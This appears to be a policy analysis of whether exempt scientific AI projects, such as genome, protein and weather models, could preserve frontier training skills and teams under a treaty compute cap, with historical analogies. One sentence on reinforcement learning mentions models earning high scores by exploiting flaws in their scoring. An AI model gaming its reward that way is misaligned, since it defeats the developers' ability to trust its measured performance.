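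Developers can get more training data from the weather record by using hourly data, earlier decades or a finer grid, but neighbouring hours are very similar and data from before satellites are less reliable. Climate simulations can supply weather that never happened, and Microsoft trained Aurora partly on such simulations. A model trained mostly on simulations would learn their errors, so real observations would still limit its accuracy.

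Larger weather models forecast better, but the gains so far look modest. Aurora's developers found that training loss fell by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend held, growing Aurora from 1.25 billion to 80 billion parameters would reduce the loss by about 9%. A weather service might well pay for that, since small improvements in a storm forecast can be valuable, but it would be a weak justification for a run thousands of times larger than today's.

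Developers of materials models face a different constraint, because they can generate as much data as their computing power allows. OMol25, a dataset that Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released in 2025, contains more than 100 million quantum-chemical calculations and took about six billion processor-core hours to produce. UMA, which was trained partly on OMol25, probably took around 10^22 FLOP to train, so a run like Grok 4's would be about 50,000 times larger. If parameters and data again grew in step, the data would have to grow more than 220-fold. Enlarging OMol25 by that much would take a machine with a million processor cores about 150 years.

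There is evidence that more data would be useful. The GNoME paper reports that the model's errors fell steadily as its training set grew, and the UMA paper used similar trends to decide how large a model to build. Faster chips and simpler approximations could also make each calculation quicker. But unless the calculations come to need much less computing relative to training, a materials project will still use most of its computing to make data.

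### What the trend suggests

Epoch AI compiled a database of biology models and similarly concluded that the availability and quality of data seemed to constrain progress in biology more than computing did. The history of training runs is consistent with this, as Villalobos and Atanasov, writing for Epoch in 2025, described rapid growth in the compute and data behind biological models from 2017 to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown.

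Epoch AI estimates that growth in the compute of the largest protein and DNA language models slowed around May 2021 to 3.7 times, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, growth slowed around May 2022 to 2.2 times. These are probably yearly rates, the unit Epoch normally uses. At 3.7 times a year, runs would grow from Evo 2's size to Grok 4's in about four years, or by early 2029. Across the plausible range of growth rates, it would take between three and almost eight years.

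The trend is uncertain, however, because it rests on only 18 language models and 17 specialised ones. Epoch's statistical tests favour a slowdown but don't rule out steady growth. More recent evidence suggests even slower growth among the largest runs. If compute had kept growing 3.7-fold a year after Evo 2, the largest run by October 2026 would have used about eight times as much as Evo 2. EDEN, the closest known successor, used slightly less than Evo 2.

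### Clusters and money for science

Scientific organisations are buying many more chips. *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems* describes a planned cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for most AI training) from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy behind Biohub. Biohub now plans to expand its computing tenfold, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028. If those GPUs were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they could repeat Evo 2's training run in about a week but would need four years to repeat Grok 4's. The cluster would be small by frontier standards, though still powerful under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

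The US government's Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department to apply AI to science, is larger. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes first awards that included an American Science Cloud to host models and data, and a consortium, ModCon, to build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out a much larger round in July 2026, with projects on subjects such as chronic disease and childhood cancer. Skinner (2026), writing for the US innovation-policy group SSTI, reports that the Energy Department made 278 awards sharing up to $5 billion.

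Renting a frontier cluster of 100,000 H100s at $2 to $3 each an hour costs about $1.8 billion to $2.6 billion a year, so the $5 billion would cover two or three years. Split evenly, the money comes to $18 million an award, which must also pay for scientists, robots and experiments. An average award spent entirely on computing would buy roughly 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, four to six times Evo 2's total. A single project could therefore afford a run well above the strictest proposed cap, but filling the cluster would take roughly 100 to 150 such projects every year.

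The Energy Department's machines matter more here than its grants. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a planned system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. Argonne says its computing centre is already supporting Genesis projects. One of the laboratory's newly funded projects is an AI system to predict how tiny flaws form and change inside materials. National laboratories normally share their machines among many users, so no single scientific model will necessarily fill a cluster that large. But a scientific institution could own frontier-scale hardware without needing one enormous run to justify it.

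### Would a cap push idle chips into science?

A strict cap would free some of the chips that companies now use for frontier training. Many would run existing models for customers instead, which the MIRI draft allows under monitoring. If enough chips remained idle, their owners would cut prices, perhaps almost to the cost of electricity. An H100 in a data centre draws about a kilowatt, which costs about 10 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that price, a run like Evo 2's would cost around $160,000, compared with $3 million to $5 million at normal rental prices.

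Cheap chips would help most in fields where computing can produce the data, such as materials and climate, and would do less for a biologist who lacks laboratory measurements. Funders are now paying to produce more biological data. Biohub says that an accurate predictive model of the cell will require "orders of magnitude more data than is currently available", and its Virtual Biology Initiative has budgeted more than $500 million to produce it. The US Energy Department and National Institutes of Health have joined a wider effort worth nearly $2 billion. If these programmes succeed, they will remove one of the main obstacles to larger training runs, though probably not for several years.

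Investors' money would move to scientific models less readily than the chips would. Companies pay for frontier runs because they expect to sell a general-purpose product to millions of customers, and few scientific models have a comparable market. Drug discovery could attract some of the money, but even with a larger protein model, a drug company would still have to pay for years of clinical trials.

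A government or company might still fund oversized scientific runs to keep a cluster and its engineers ready for the end of the treaty. It could repeat the data more often than necessary or train a model far larger than the data justified, even though the science would gain little. Data shortages limit what a scientist would sensibly ask for, but they can't be relied on to restrain someone whose real aim is practice. The scaling studies would at least help an inspector recognise a request that made little scientific sense.

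### Filling a cluster without training

Using a finished model can take more compute than training it. Suppose a geneticist used Evo 2 to score all of the roughly nine billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, with about 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA each time. At 2 FLOP per parameter per letter, the job would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well over twice the compute used for training. It would occupy the 100,000 chips for almost two days.

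Protein predictions could occupy them for much longer. Biohub has published an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, which it calls the largest application of AI to protein biology. Rives says his team's structure model takes seconds per protein. At five seconds each, the cluster could reproduce the atlas in about 15 hours. But biologists also want to know which proteins bind to each other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of proteins. Testing 20,000 human proteins against each protein in the atlas would take about 35 years at the same speed. Only a small part of that work would be worth doing, but the number of possible predictions is practically unlimited.

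Weather forecasting needs little computing power. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, to see how far the outcomes diverge. At GraphCast's speed of a minute per forecast on one chip, 100,000 chips would need about a day to make 10,000 forecasts for every day of the past 40 years. Ensembles would fill a frontier cluster only if the models became far larger or forecasters needed far more runs.

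Simulations that generate training data could use almost any amount of computing power, but AI chips are not ideal for them. Many quantum-chemical programs use 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Some programs would also need substantial rewriting to run well on AI chips, so owners of idle hardware couldn't simply switch it all to chemistry.

Most of this work divides into separate tasks. If a chip fails while working on one protein, another can redo that protein without interrupting the rest. A large training run needs thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks. Some climate simulations also link thousands of processors closely, but their engineers are solving physical equations and don't have to keep a neural network learning properly. A frontier team could therefore run a full cluster for years without practising the hardest parts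 of frontier training. The hardware would still be powered, cooled and working, and if it kept its fast connections, its owner could return it to frontier training as soon as a team was able to use it.

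## Which frontier engineering skills does training a scientific model exercise?

Training a large genome or protein model takes many of the same skills as pre-training a language model. Engineers split the model across many chips, calculate in low precision, use smaller trials to plan the final run and clean very large datasets. But the largest of these runs, Evo 2, used only about 2,000 chips, and at that size a hardware failure might stop the job once a day. On 100,000 chips, a failure would stop it about every half hour, too often for anyone to handle by hand. Building the best-known scientific models also gives developers no practice in the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a general agent.

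### Splitting a model over many chips

A model like Evo 2 is too large to train on one chip. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. Evo 2's 40.3 billion parameters therefore need about 645 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Engineers must split the model across at least nine chips, even before counting the memory needed to process data. They have five main ways to divide the work, and large runs combine several.

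Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the same model but different examples, then averages the resulting adjustments. It is the simplest method, but it can't use more copies of the model than there are examples in a batch. In the sharded version, each chip stores only a slice of the model and fetches the other slices when it needs them.

Tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying an input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. One chip can take half the columns of A and the matching rows of B, and a second chip can take the rest:

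xAB = xA₁B₁ + xA₂B₂

Each chip computes one term, and then the chips add the two terms. They have to do this in every layer, so engineers usually keep these chips inside one server, where the connections are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into stages and puts each stage on different chips. The later stages are idle until the first examples reach them, and the early stages are idle once they finish the last ones. With p stages and m examples in each step, the chips are idle for about (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1) of the time.

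Expert parallelism is for models like DeepSeek V3, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens must be sent to the right chips and the results sent back. Engineers must also prevent an expert that receives too many tokens from holding up the rest.

Context parallelism splits a single long input, such as a chromosome or a book, across chips. The chips must keep exchanging information because the meaning of one piece can depend on another piece far away in the input.

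### Why the number of chips matters

In most training runs, every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next, so one failure stops the whole job. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. After a failure, they replace the faulty chip, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

Suppose that each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, independently of the others:

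time between stops = 50,000 hours ÷ number of chips

A job on 2,000 chips would stop every 25 hours, and a job on 100,000 chips every 30 minutes. The chance of running for any given hour without a failure would be 96% for the smaller job and 14% for the larger one.

The 50,000-hour figure is an assumption, but Meta's experience suggests it is about right. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. That is roughly one every three hours, or one per about 50,000 hours of chip time. Meta traced about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

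Recovery has to become much faster as a cluster grows. Saving checkpoints too often wastes time, but saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. John Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives a rule for the best compromise:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If a save takes one minute, the 2,000-chip job should save about every 55 minutes and would lose less than 4% of its time to saving and repeated work. The 100,000-chip job should save about every eight minutes and would still lose about 26%, before counting the time to find the fault and restart. If an engineer took an hour to restart the job by hand after every failure, the delay would be a nuisance on the smaller job, which fails about once a day, but would take up two-thirds of the schedule on the larger one.

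More recent accounts show how frontier teams avoid such losses. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre, with hardware interruptions several times an hour. When some chips fail, the others carry on without them, which reduces the delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. The chips spent about 93% of the time computing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% productive time over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Large clusters can also cause power problems. Meta found that when thousands of chips paused or resumed together, the data centre's power demand could jump by tens of megawatts.

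Scientific teams face far fewer failures than frontier teams. At the assumed rate, one of GraphCast's 32 TPUs would fail every 65 days on average, so its four-week run would probably finish without interruption. Evo 2's run would stop 30 to 40 times, and a run like Grok 4's about 7,000 times.

### Precision, trial runs, data and reinforcement learning

Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but rounding errors can build up until training goes wrong. Engineers have to find out which calculations tolerate the rounding and keep the rest at higher precision. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips add 4-bit formats, so engineers face this problem again with each generation of hardware.

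Few developers can afford to repeat a frontier run, so they first run scaling experiments, in which they train a series of small models, measure how the error falls with more parameters and data, and extrapolate to choose the size of the final model. They also use small models to find settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights. They curate the data by removing duplicates and poor material, choosing how much of each source to include, and changing the mixture as training proceeds.

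Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. A single attempt at repairing a piece of software can involve hundreds of actions. The team must run thousands of simulated computers alongside the training and keep the model from earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed it using about as much compute as pre-training.

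### Evo 2: new layers and very long sequences

Evo 2's developers had to solve several problems familiar from language models and some that were not. Most language models are Transformers, whose attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples that work, which is a serious obstacle to processing a million letters of DNA at once. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers replaced most of the attention layers with convolutions, which combine each letter with others through a learned filter. The filters cover seven letters, 128 letters or the whole sequence.

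Standard software ran these convolutions slowly, so the team wrote GPU programs that rearrange them into large matrix multiplications, which AI chips do fastest. At 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the new design trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than the team's own optimised Transformer. This programming skill is scarce in frontier laboratories too, because a small gain in speed saves a lot of money on a large run.

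Ku and colleagues also tested four arrangements of layers, each in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion letters of DNA. Perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guessed blindly among the four letters, fell from 3.09 with attention layers alone to 2.83 with a mixture of all three convolutions. Each trial took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, so the team would have needed approval under the MIRI draft even for these experiments.

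For the full run, Brixi and colleagues combined data, tensor and context parallelism with 8-bit arithmetic. They began with sequences of 1,024 letters, moved to 8,192, and used the last 600 billion letters to extend the context in three stages to about a million. The batch stayed at 16.8 million letters throughout, so at the longest context it held only 16 sequences. Data parallelism alone would have used only 16 of the 2,048 chips in Evo 2's cluster. In the speed tests at that length, 128 chips shared each sequence, so 16 sequences would occupy the whole cluster.

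The team took one part of its solution, a way to give each chip a similar load, from Llama 3. In an attention layer, later tokens take more computation because each one attends to all the tokens before it. Engineers can cut a sequence into eight pieces for four chips, then give the first chip pieces 1 and 8, the second chip pieces 2 and 7, and so on. An engineer who learned this method on DNA could use it unchanged on text.

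*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes later work that went further, extending a one-billion-parameter genome model's context from 8,000 to 16 million tokens on NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems. Each GPU sustained between 443 and 461 trillion operations a second from 128,000 tokens up to 16 million, so longer sequences barely reduced its speed. Few language models accept inputs that long. Genome projects may therefore keep skills in context parallelism at or near the frontier, although a one-billion-parameter model is much easier to divide than a frontier model.

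Data curation was also a large job. Brixi and colleagues downloaded 16,704 genomes of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. Removing near-duplicates and poor sequences left 15,032 genomes and cut the total from an estimated 10.7 trillion letters to 6.98 trillion. The team gave repetitive DNA a tenth of the normal weight in training and favoured the regions around genes during pre-training. Language-model developers filter and weight web pages in much the same way, so the methods carry over, but knowing which stretches of DNA matter doesn't help a developer choose text for a language model.

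Less is known about how the team dealt with failures. The paper's section on pre-training infrastructure covers software, parallelism and precision, but not failed chips or restarts. At 34% utilisation, the best achieved in speed tests of the 40-billion-parameter model, the whole run would have taken about 37 days. The Arc Institute reported "several months", and hardware trouble may explain part of the gap. However, the chips belonged to a cloud service that NVIDIA describes as "fully managed", so the model's engineers may have had little to do with replacing failed chips.

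### ESM3: keeping a very deep network stable

ESM3's largest version has 98 billion parameters in 216 layers, compared with 126 layers in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has four times as many parameters. Very deep networks are hard to train because small errors can grow from layer to layer until the model's predictions suddenly get worse. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports that this happened in early trials. The team rescaled some of the values inside the attention layers, raised the learning rate more gradually at the start, and hid less of each protein for the model to fill in. The final run then had no stability problems.

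Much of this knowledge applies to other kinds of model. ORBIT, a climate model, uses the same rescaling, as do Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. Hayes et al. also tuned the learning rate on small models, then reduced it for larger ones in proportion to the square root of the number of parameters. The 98-billion-parameter model is 70 times the size of the smallest one, so it needed a learning rate about eight times lower. They chose model size and the amount of training data by extrapolating from a series of smaller runs, as is standard for language models.

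According to the same supplement, the largest model trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, which confirms that it went through its data more than twice. The developers grouped similar proteins and limited each group to 20 members so that common families would not dominate. They also trained a separate model to generate new sequences for known protein shapes, and they used a generated sequence half the time when a protein's structure was available. Language-model developers now also use synthetic data heavily, though they need different ways to check its quality.

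Training ESM3 appears to have required fewer ways of dividing the model. The paper reports sharded data parallelism and a mixture of 8-, 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, but its infrastructure section names no tensor, pipeline or context parallelism. That is plausible because the model needs only about 1.6 terabytes by the 16-byte rule, which sharding can spread over 20 or more H100s, and most proteins are only a few hundred amino acids long. The section also doesn't discuss hardware failures, though at 40% utilisation and the assumed failure rate, they would have stopped the run about 15 times.

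### ORBIT and AERIS: whole supercomputers for a short time

The supercomputer weather models come closest to frontier training in the number of chips. Wang and colleagues fitted three kinds of parallelism to the wiring of Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. They kept tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication, inside each node (a single server). They used sharded data parallelism between neighbouring nodes and ordinary data parallelism, which needs the least communication, between larger groups of nodes. They worked on AMD hardware, which had less ready-made software than NVIDIA's. A government that had lost access to NVIDIA chips would value that experience.

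Their test on 49,152 GPUs used about 24,600 cards, because each of Frontier's AMD cards contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. The whole machine has fewer than 38,000 cards. Hatanpää and colleagues used 60,480 Intel cards for AERIS, the closest any of these projects has come to a 100,000-chip job.

AERIS also used pipeline parallelism and a method designed for maps, which assigns different windows of the same global map to different nodes. This works because the model's attention layers compare points only within each square window. One copy of the 40-billion-parameter model occupied 720 nodes (36 groups of windows × 20 pipeline stages), and fourteen copies filled the 10,080 nodes. The job reached 38% utilisation, at the lower end of the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.

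The 80-billion-parameter version reached only 24%, and much of the drop comes from idle time predicted by the pipeline formula. Each copy of the smaller model had 20 stages and 140 examples per step, so its chips should have been idle about 12% of the time. The larger model had 26 stages and only 52 examples, which raises the idle share to about 32%. Balancing pipeline length against batch size is a routine problem in frontier training, and these engineers faced it on a larger machine than most companies own.

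They also ran into bugs that appear only when many processors communicate at once. On Argonne's machine, they sent data between nodes while the chips kept calculating. When they tried this on other systems, jobs hung or reached a deadlock, in which processors wait for each other indefinitely.

But the full-machine jobs were speed tests. At the measured rate, Hatanpää and colleagues calculate that fully training the 40-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours. If Intel's cards failed as often as the chips in the example above, failures among the 60,480 cards would stop the run every 50 minutes, or about 18 times in total. Engineers can repeat a short speed test that fails, so they don't need the automatic recovery that a frontier team depends on for months. The account of AERIS's software doesn't describe any.

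### The skills compared

The table grades each project on its published record. "Practised" means the developers describe using the skill in a large run or in serious preparation for one. "Partly" means they used a smaller or different version of it, or the evidence is indirect. "Not practised" means the record shows no sign of the skill, which is weaker evidence when a paper gives little detail about its infrastructure.

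| Skill | Evo 2 | ESM3 | ORBIT and AERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Practised: sharded, on 2,048 chips | Practised: sharded | Practised: 14 copies of one AERIS model |
| Tensor parallelism | Practised: up to 64 chips in tests | Not practised: none named | Practised: within ORBIT's nodes |
| Pipeline parallelism | Not practised: none named | Not practised: none named | Practised: 20 stages in AERIS |
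| Expert parallelism | Not practised: no experts in the design | Not practised: no experts in the design | Not practised: no experts in the design |
| Context parallelism | Practised: million-letter sequences | Not practised: none named | Practised: AERIS divides each global map |
| Failure recovery | Partly: 30 to 40 stops expected, none described | Partly: about 15 stops expected, none described | Not practised: full-machine jobs were speed tests |
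| Low-precision arithmetic | Practised: 8-bit | Practised: 8-bit | Partly: 16-bit |
| Scaling experiments | Practised: layer designs compared at 7 billion parameters | Practised: model size chosen from smaller runs | Partly: mainly tests of speed |
| Data curation | Partly: similar methods, applied to DNA | Partly: similar methods, applied to proteins | Partly: mostly ready-made archives |
| Running 100,000 chips for weeks | Not practised: 2,048 chips | Not practised: total compute equals about seven hours on such a cluster | Not practised: up to 60,480 cards, but briefly |
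| Reinforcement learning for language and agents | Not practised | Not practised: feedback on protein designs only | Not practised |

A single scientific project seems to keep pre-training skills partly in practice, and a group of exempt projects could do better. Between them, the Evo 2 and AERIS projects used every kind of parallelism except expert parallelism. UMA, the materials model, does use only some of its parameters at a time, but it is small enough to fit on one chip, so it doesn't need its experts split across chips. The lack of practice with expert parallelism matters because many leading language models now use experts. Engineers who can already divide a model in three or four ways could probably learn it quickly, since DeepSeek has published both its method and its communication software.

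The expectation that nobody would practise running 100,000 chips also fits the evidence. More projects the size of Evo 2 wouldn't change this, because each team would still see about one failure a day, but a long training run on a whole supercomputer would. Training the largest AERIS model might occupy Argonne's machine for several days, long enough to make automatic recovery worthwhile. The 100,000-chip system planned there could provide practice at that scale if one project were allowed to use all of it.

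Whether training a scientific model exercises reinforcement learning skills depends on which models count as scientific. ESM3's further training on scored protein designs used the basic idea of learning from better and worse attempts, but it did not involve conversations, software tools or long chains of actions. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) describes how the nonprofit FutureHouse applied reinforcement learning to a general-purpose language model from the French company Mistral. The resulting model, ether0, reasons in words before it proposes a molecule. An exemption that covered ether0 would let a team practise much of the reinforcement learning used in frontier reasoning models, but not the part that involves long tasks with software tools.

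Lack of practice with 100,000 chips would slow a team trying to match the frontier, but it would matter less to a team with a more modest aim. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and Evo 2 used the same number of chips. DeepSeek's engineers needed a 16-stage pipeline and expert parallelism across 64 chips, neither of which the Evo 2 team describes using, but they did not need experience with a cluster that fails every half hour. A team that trained genome models throughout a treaty could therefore stay close to being able to pre-train a general-purpose model that was strong by the standards of late 2024.

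## Would exempt projects hold frontier teams together?

Exempt scientific projects could probably employ the few hundred people who matter most to frontier training, but not the thousands who work alongside them. Building each of the largest scientific models takes a few dozen people, and researchers already move between scientific and frontier work fairly easily. If a scattered team needed a year to recover, keeping the team together and in practice would cut the time to repeat a run like Grok 4's from about 17 months to five. The jobs would also give skilled people a reason to stay in open research instead of selling their knowledge to someone outside the treaty.

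### How many people build each kind of model?

Scher and colleagues counted the contributors to six general-purpose models. The table shows their counts alongside the number of listed authors for four scientific models.

| Model | Developer | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (general-purpose) | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (general-purpose) | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 (general-purpose) | OpenAI | 470 |
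| DeepSeek-V3 (general-purpose) | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 (general-purpose) | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (general-purpose) | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | Arc Institute and partners | 52 |
| AlphaFold 3 (proteins) | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 48 |
| ESM3 (proteins) | EvolutionaryScale | 25 |
| GraphCast (weather) | Google DeepMind | 18 |

The six general-purpose lists total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues raise that to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, because Anthropic, xAI and others don't publish comparable details. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who was then running Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150". This is one recruiter's unchecked impression,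 but it is the only published figure for the people a government would most want back.

Author lists are a poor measure of teams. Each company decides whom to credit, and a long list can include people who tested the model's safety or built products around it. Evo 2's list has the same problem on a smaller scale. It includes Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe and co-founded the Arc Institute, and seven people from Goodfire, a company that studied what the model had learned. Author lists also usually leave out the data-centre staff who replace broken chips.

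Brixi and colleagues mark 22 of Evo 2's 52 authors as core contributors. Three of the 22 worked at NVIDIA, and several others are biologists, so probably closer to ten people than 50 could split a model across 2,000 chips and keep it training. They may have had more practice than the description of the final run suggests, because Brixi and colleagues also list pipeline parallelism among the engineering challenges they overcame.

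### Jobs for hundreds, but not for thousands

Seven projects with core teams the size of Evo 2's could employ Luan's 150 people. If biologists and other scientists filled half the posts, it would take 14 projects. Employing all 5,000 technical staff would take about 230 projects, or 450 if half the posts went to scientists. Only three scientific training runs are known to have passed 10^24 FLOP, so even 14 projects of that size would be a large expansion, though funders could afford it. Hundreds of projects would have to share the same limited supply of genomes and proteins.

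Pay points to a similar conclusion. Financial Express' *IITian rejects Meta’s million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup* describes Meta's offer to Rishabh Agarwal, a reinforcement learning specialist, which he put at "an order of magnitude higher" than $1 million. Employing 150 people at $10 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, more than most scientific funders could justify. But a strict cap would remove the companies that bid salaries up to that level. At $1 million each, the 150 would cost $150 million a year and the full 5,000 would cost $5 billion a year, as much as the whole Genesis Mission round announced in July 2026.

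Many of the other 4,850 could still find work maintaining software and serving customers, because the companies would go on selling access to existing models. They would keep some of their skills, particularly in running big clusters, but they would get no practice at the decisions that come up in a frontier training run.

### Researchers already move in both directions

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, is the clearest example of a frontier engineer working on a scientific model. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), he spent part of a sabbatical helping Evo 2 handle very long DNA sequences. The Evo 2 preprint lists him as a core contributor and independent researcher, with OpenAI as his present address. He was useful on a genome model almost at once, and he returned to his job at OpenAI afterward.

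The developers of ESM3 have stayed together through two changes of employer. Alex Rives and his colleagues built the earlier ESM protein models at Meta, which closed their group in 2023. Several of them then founded EvolutionaryScale and trained ESM3. Biohub took over the company in late 2025 and made Rives its head of science. So a specialised group can stay together after leaving the company that assembled it, if someone funds the next model. But this group worked on proteins throughout, so its history is weaker evidence that a language-model team would stay together if it had to switch to proteins.

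Staff at Google DeepMind can move from scientific models to frontier models without changing employer, because the company that built AlphaFold, GraphCast and GNoME also builds Gemini. Oriol Vinyals was an author of GraphCast and became a technical lead for Gemini. John Jumper led the AlphaFold team. Roy, Love and Metz, in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic*, describe him as a key member of Google's AI coding team by June 2026, when he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. His career matters for breakout because a government would need its scientists to make the same move from a scientific model to frontier products, though he is only one person and an unusually able one.

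Other researchers have recently left frontier laboratories for science. Liam Fedus, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led GNoME at DeepMind. Their company raised $300 million in its first funding round. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product. In August 2026, Vinyals left Google to start Discovery Loop with Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, three of Google's best-known engineers and researchers. The company plans to apply AI to biology, drug discovery, materials and chip design.

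These moves show that science can attract frontier researchers, but a narrow exemption would probably attract fewer than they suggest. Periodic Labs is building systems that read the literature, form hypotheses, direct robots to test them and learn from the results through reinforcement learning. Such systems are much closer to general agents than to a model like GraphCast. Discovery Loop will start by using its system to improve its own machine-learning algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). The MIRI draft would restrict that research however the company described itself. People who left OpenAI or Google to build an AI scientist might not stay to make small improvements to a weather model.

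Frontier teams also change constantly without any treaty. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz moved to Meta in August 2026, after rejoining OpenAI only that year from the start-up Thinking Machines. John Jumper was the third senior researcher to leave DeepMind in three months, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI days earlier, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had founded his own company.

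Laboratories keep working despite these departures by hiring from one another. A government planning a breakout would likewise need enough skilled people it could recruit, not the original staff of OpenAI or DeepMind. Exempt projects could supply those people even if no single project kept a whole team.

### German aviation after 1919

Germany once kept a forbidden skill alive through permitted work. The Treaty of Versailles barred it from having a military or naval air force. The treaty also banned the manufacture of all aircraft for six months, and the Allies later extended that ban to 1922. They then allowed civil aircraft but limited their performance, for example to a top speed of about 170 kilometres an hour and a payload of 600 kilograms. Most of those limits ended in 1926.

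The Allies did not restrict gliders, which have no engines. Enthusiasts held a national competition on the Wasserkuppe, a mountain in central Germany, from 1920, and gliding clubs later trained thousands of young pilots. Aircraft designers also practised on gliders. Alexander Lippisch worked on them at the Wasserkuppe before he designed the rocket-powered Me 163 fighter, and Willy Messerschmitt built them before he built warplanes.

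Civil aviation preserved the larger organisation. The airline Luft Hansa, founded in 1926 with state support, employed pilots, mechanics and navigators and gave aircraft factories a customer. One of its directors, Erhard Milch, became the senior official in Hermann Göring's new air ministry in 1933. Germany announced the existence of the Luftwaffe in March 1935, little more than two years after Hitler took power. Building it would have taken longer without trained crews, working factories and experienced managers.

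Permitted flying didn't give German pilots all the training they needed. From 1925 to 1933, the German army ran a secret flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where pilots trained in fighters. They could not learn air combat in gliders and airliners, just as engineers working on genome models can't get practice with 100,000 chips or with language-model agents. The secret school also makes it hard to say how much of the Luftwaffe's rapid growth came from the lawful activities.

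The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Most of the limits on civil aircraft were lifted about nine years before Germany began to rearm openly in 1935, so the case largely involves an ordinary aviation industry rather than a narrow exemption. Flying is also an individual skill, and an air force can add pilots one at a time, whereas a frontier training run depends on a few people who understand one very complicated system. Finally, an AI laboratory can store its software, training records and finished models, and a future team could start from those files even if everyone on the old team had retired.

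### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) is a better-documented case. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the centre in Moscow. It began work in 1994, paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

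The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) funded more than 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*. The US National Academies report that its grants reached more than 12,000 scientists and engineers in five countries. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* lists keeping scientific talent in Russia among the ISTC's declared aims, so preserving skill was part of the plan. The ISTC and other international programmes provided 30% of the 1995 income of the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics laboratory in St Petersburg, according to the National Academies.

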